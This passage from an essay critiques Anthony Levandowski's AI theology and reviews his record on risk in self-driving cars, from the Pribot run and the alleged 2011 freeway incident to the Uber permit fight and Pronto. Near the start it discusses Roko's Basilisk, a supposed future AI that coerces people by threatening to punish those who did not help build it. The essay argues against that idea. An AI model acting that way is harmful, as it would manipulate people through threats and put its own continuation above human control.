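The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager. The 17th-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God because believing requires little sacrifice and the possible reward is infinite. A standard objection is that there are many possible gods, and one might punish exactly what another rewards. If an infinite reward and an infinite punishment are both possible, the expected value is undefined and the wager can't show which choice is better. A further weakness of betting on AI is that the people who build it can affect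 whether it turns out grateful, indifferent or hostile, while Pascal's gambler cannot change what God is like. Time spent on alignment could change the odds for everyone, including people who never worship.

When the church closed, Axios compared some believers' view that God will punish the unfaithful with a fear among a few people in AI that a future machine might "somehow go back in time" and torture those who did not help create it. This idea is usually called Roko's Basilisk, after a user of the web forum LessWrong. In Epstein's account, it does not need time travel. The future AI punishes people who failed to do all they could to bring it about, and the prospect of punishment gives people a reason to help now.

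Such an AI would make it dangerous to do nothing, which would change the last column of the table. But it would punish people for not helping to build it, so prayer alone would not protect them. It would also have little reason to carry out the threat, because torturing people after it existed could not make it exist any sooner. And it is just as easy to imagine an AI that punishes people for rushing its creation. Levandowski's version is gentler and emphasizes favor for helpers more than torment for everyone else, but he never showed why people should expect an AI that rewards its helpers rather than one that doesn't care who helped.

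## How Levandowski treated risk in self-driving vehicles

Levandowski asked people to welcome a machine that nobody could restrain. For most of his career he had been putting machines in charge of vehicles, often on busy public roads. His own statements, other people's accounts of what he did, and the products he built show how he weighed speed against safety, though they are not always consistent.

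### The driverless Prius

In 2008 a Discovery Channel show asked to borrow Levandowski's self-driving motorcycle to deliver a pizza. The motorcycle was already in the Smithsonian, so he offered to build a car instead. Levandowski writes on his website that Google did not want to take part and wanted it "super clear" that this was his side project. His own mapping company, 510 Systems, also declined because of the liability. He later told the Guardian that Google liked the idea but worried that one of its engineers would build a car that crashed and killed someone. So he set up a separate company, Anthony's Robots, with its own liability insurance, according to CBS News' *Robotic Prius Takes Itself For A Spin*.

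The car, called Pribot, made the 25-minute trip from the San Francisco waterfront over the Bay Bridge to Treasure Island that September. Levandowski had driven the route beforehand to make a laser map, and Pribot steered by comparing new laser scans with the map. It could not predict what pedestrians or other drivers would do, as Harris explains in *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google’s First Self-Driving Car*, so the organizers cleared the route of traffic and police escorted the car the whole way. It crossed the bridge without trouble but then scraped a wall on the exit ramp. Bryon Majusiak, an engineer at 510 Systems, told Harris that nobody had thought to give the car its own dimensions.

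That was a basic thing to forget, but because the road was empty, the mistake damaged only some bodywork. Google's worry would have been reasonable for a car in ordinary traffic, but these precautions kept the danger to the public small. Levandowski may not deserve all the credit for them, since the police and the producers had their own reasons to be careful.

Levandowski also worked with regulators at times. In 2011 he lobbied Nevada to allow tests of self-driving cars, and in May 2012 he sat in the passenger seat while a Google Prius passed the first state license test for a self-driving car.

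### The alleged crash at Google

The most serious allegation about Levandowski's driving comes from Charles Duhigg's October 2018 article in the New Yorker, which Salon's *Google engineer triggered self-driving car accident that went unreported* (2018) quotes at length. By this account, Google executive Isaac Taylor learned in 2011 that Levandowski had modified the test cars' software while Taylor was on paternity leave, so that Levandowski could take them on off-limits routes. The two men shouted at each other. Levandowski said the only way to show Taylor why he was right was to go for a ride, and they set off in a self-driving Prius with Levandowski as safety driver, at the wheel and ready to take over.

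On the freeway, the Prius passed an on-ramp and boxed in a Toyota Camry. A human driver could have slowed down to let the Camry merge, but Google's software could not handle the situation, and the cars sped on side by side. The Camry's driver jerked onto the right shoulder, veered back to the left and spun across the freeway into the median. Levandowski swerved hard to avoid the Camry, injuring Taylor's spine so badly that he eventually needed several operations. The two men did not go back to check on the other driver, and nobody told the police that a self-driving car had played a part, according to the passage quoted in Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case*.

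Duhigg cites "people with knowledge of events that day" for what happened on the freeway and an unnamed Google executive for the shouting match. Google called the freeway incident an "unfortunate single-car accident," blamed the other driver for not giving way, and refused to show Duhigg the video or give the exact date and place. The reports that quote his article at length mention no denial from Levandowski.

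The evidence for the near-collision is fairly good. Duhigg's unnamed sources might well have made Levandowski look worse than he was, since their company had accused him of theft. But the story also embarrasses Google, which disputed who was to blame, not whether the incident happened. Google's reply is also compatible with most of Duhigg's account. A merging driver normally has to give way, so the Camry's driver could have been legally at fault even if an ordinary human driving the Prius would have prevented the accident. The claim that Levandowski changed the software to get around the route limits is weaker, because it depends on unnamed sources and Google's quoted reply does not address it.

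Duhigg also reports that Levandowski emailed colleagues a video of the incident under the subject line "Prius vs. Camry," defended the incident as a valuable source of data, and kept taking cars on unofficial routes. If that is true, it is worse than the original misjudgment, because by then he knew what could happen. Google left him in his leadership role.

Former Google executives told Duhigg that the project had more than a dozen accidents, at least three of them serious. It would be unfair to blame Levandowski for all of them. In one, a test car braked suddenly because its software could not tell a yellow light from a red one, and a pickup truck hit it. Salon did not connect him with that crash. California did not require companies to report such collisions until 2014.

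### What he said about safety

In 2018, Levandowski told Duhigg that for anyone whose job is to advance technology, "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern." "It's always safer to leave the car in the driveway," he said, and a person who did so would never learn from a real mistake. But two years earlier, as head of Uber's self-driving program, he had called safety "of course our top priority" in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*. That was a prepared statement for a press call during a dispute with regulators, so his remark to Duhigg is probably closer to what he thought.

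The remark, which appalled Jalopnik, has some merit, because a developer that accepted no risk at all would never test a car on a road. In his 2016 statement, Levandowski also put traffic deaths at 1.3 million a year. If self-driving cars could prevent just 1 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 13,000 more people killed. This is a serious argument for moving quickly, provided that taking risks in testing brings safe cars sooner.

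The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* found the remark hard to argue with but pointed out that Google's safety drivers were not the only people in danger. The driver of the Camry had not agreed to any risk, whereas Taylor had at least agreed to get into the Prius.

Two of Levandowski's text messages to Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, also came up at the Waymo trial. In one he wrote that "second place is first looser [sic]," according to CBS News. In the other, from March 2016, he proposed a strategy to "take all the shortcuts we can find," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kalanick tells court he ‘wasn’t aware’ of Uber report*. The two men were working out Uber's purchase of Otto at the time and wanted to catch up with Google. The messages are good evidence that Levandowski was in a hurry, but he does not mention cutting corners on vehicle safety in either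 of them.

### Uber's test in San Francisco

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a state testing permit, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered it to stop. Twenty other companies, including Google, Tesla and Ford, already had permits, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016).

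Levandowski refused to get a California permit for Uber's self-driving cars. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator," and he said Uber's cars could not do that. Each had a driver and an engineer in the front seats. He classed the cars with Tesla's Autopilot and other driver aids, which needed no permit, and complained that the DMV had never explained the difference.

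The complaint was fair, and the regulation's literal wording gave Levandowski some support. But under his reading, a company would need a testing permit only once its cars could drive without a human, and a permit is most useful while the cars are still unfinished. The permit also required companies to report accidents to the state. Levandowski said he thought such reports were important for building trust, but that the regulation "doesn't apply to us."

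The dispute lasted a week. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber halted the test, as Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*. By March 2017 the company had given in and said it would seek permits, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017).

By then Uber's safety claims had also suffered. The company had blamed human error for its cars' traffic violations, but the New York Times, citing two anonymous employees and internal documents, reported that the mapping software was at fault and had missed at least six red lights (Morris, 2017, *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*). Levandowski had defended going without a permit by arguing that highly trained operators made the cars no different from any others on the road. The report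 weakened that argument too, because when one of the cars ran a red light, its operator had failed to stop it.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Days earlier Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit's testing operations, had warned executives that "cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and called for a culture rooted in safety, according to Fortune (2018). Levandowski had run the same unit, but Uber fired him ten months before the crash, so he had no direct part in it. Miller later became chief safety officer at Levandowski's company Pronto, and giving the job to someone who had put such a warning in writing counts in Levandowski's favor.

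### From highways to quarries

Pronto's first product, the driver-assistance system Copilot, cost about $5,000 per truck and controlled the steering, throttle and brakes. It was a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, so the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. At Otto, Levandowski had promoted Level 5 trucks, which would need no driver anywhere. In FreightWaves' *Tech pioneer Levandowski talks state of autonomous trucking at Transparency 2019* (2019), he mentions "hard-learned lessons" and dismisses the "mythical idea of having a truck with nobody in it."

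Copilot relied mainly on cameras and had no lidar, according to CCJ's *Google, Otto and Uber expat Levandowski discusses his latest autonomous venture*. The choice was striking because Levandowski had run Google's lidar team, and most experts at the time thought lidar was essential for driverless cars. Leaving out lidar is easier to defend when a human is always watching, but safety then depends heavily on how well that person watches.

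In October 2018, Levandowski demonstrated Pronto's technology by sitting behind the wheel of a Prius as it drove about 3,100 miles from San Francisco to New York. The company said he did not intervene except for fuel and rest stops, but it released only a time-lapse video, so outsiders could not easily verify this. CCJ reports that the drive took a few attempts.

A reporter went through the video frame by frame for KQED's *Anthony Levandowski*. The car crossed the Golden Gate Bridge at 55 miles per hour, 10 over the limit. Pronto said the car was keeping up with traffic and that driving slower would have broken the law. A California Highway Patrol officer flatly rejected this. The car also spent long stretches in the left lane because the team wanted to reduce merges. About 40 minutes into the trip, it sped up to 72 miles per hour on a ramp, ran out of lane behind a slow dump truck and braked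 to 17 miles per hour on the freeway.

The alleged 2011 incident also involved a merge that went wrong. Merging is hard for software because each driver has to guess what the other will do. In the record attempt, a safety driver hoping to cross the country without touching the controls also had a reason to wait too long before taking over.

Pronto next moved into quarries and mines, which have fewer of these problems. The operator decides who enters the site, trains everyone there and can tell them how to behave around the trucks, so Pronto doesn't have to predict the behavior of every stranger on the road. The vehicles repeat a small number of routes, which engineers can map in advance, and speeds are usually lower than on a freeway. If the software meets something it cannot handle, it can often stop the truck, whereas stopping in a freeway lane can cause a crash. A haul truck can still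 easily kill a worker, so someone has to keep the site closed and enforce the rules. The Pribot run also relied on restricted access, but the police could keep the Bay Bridge clear for only one morning.

### His forecasts and the robotaxis of 2026

Levandowski's predictions about self-driving have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 2008 he told CBS News that within three years drivers would be able to buy a kit that kept a car in its lane and matched the speed of the vehicle in front. A decade later his company was preparing to sell something similar for trucks.

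By 2019 he had become much more cautious. At a summit on autonomous vehicles that year, he said the technology needed a fundamental breakthrough in artificial intelligence to move forward. In October 2022 Bloomberg reported that he doubted self-driving cars would become mainstream in the near future.

The doubts of 2022 now look too pessimistic. Less than four years later, passengers could book autonomous vehicles on Uber in seven cities, and the company expected to offer them in as many as 15 by the end of 2026, according to *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026). Those figures exclude rides that Waymo sells through its own app. Uber plans to spend more than $10 billion on autonomous vehicles over the coming years, and its investors worry that robotaxis will take its customers. Most cities still have no robotaxis, however, and Uber's chief executive expects them to spread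 more slowly than other AI has.

The 2019 remark is harder to judge because Levandowski did not say what would count as a fundamental breakthrough. AI has improved greatly since then, so he could say the breakthrough came. He may also have changed his mind about the market. If the disputed report about his work at Atoms is right, he has gone back to robotaxis.

### Does the record bear on superintelligence?

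Levandowski has arguably always preferred to act first and deal with the consequences later. He put a car on the Bay Bridge when neither his employer nor his own start-up wanted to be involved, allegedly took test cars where they were not supposed to go, and kept Uber's cars on the road after the state had told him to stop. "In technology, all that matters is tomorrow," he told Duhigg. Someone with this history might well find it natural to welcome a superintelligence and call attempts to restrain it futile, so his theology may come from habit rather than reasoning.

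That would explain why he doubts that people could control a superintelligence, but it would not make him wrong. What happened on a California freeway in 2011 has no bearing on the question, and several researchers who want AI companies to slow down share his doubts. His conduct is also less consistent than the case against him suggests, since he eventually chose a business that keeps its vehicles away from the public.

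Levandowski's record matters more when he offers only his own confidence as support. He called superintelligence "guaranteed" and hoped it would treat its helpers kindly. His forecasts about cars, a subject he knew far better, are a reason not to accept either idea on his word.

Levandowski's remark about learning from real mistakes also raises a problem for his own argument. Engineers can learn from a crash because they can take the car off the road, study what happened and change the software. But Levandowski believes a superintelligence would be too strong for anyone to restrain. If he is right, people might have no chance to correct a mistake in how they built it.
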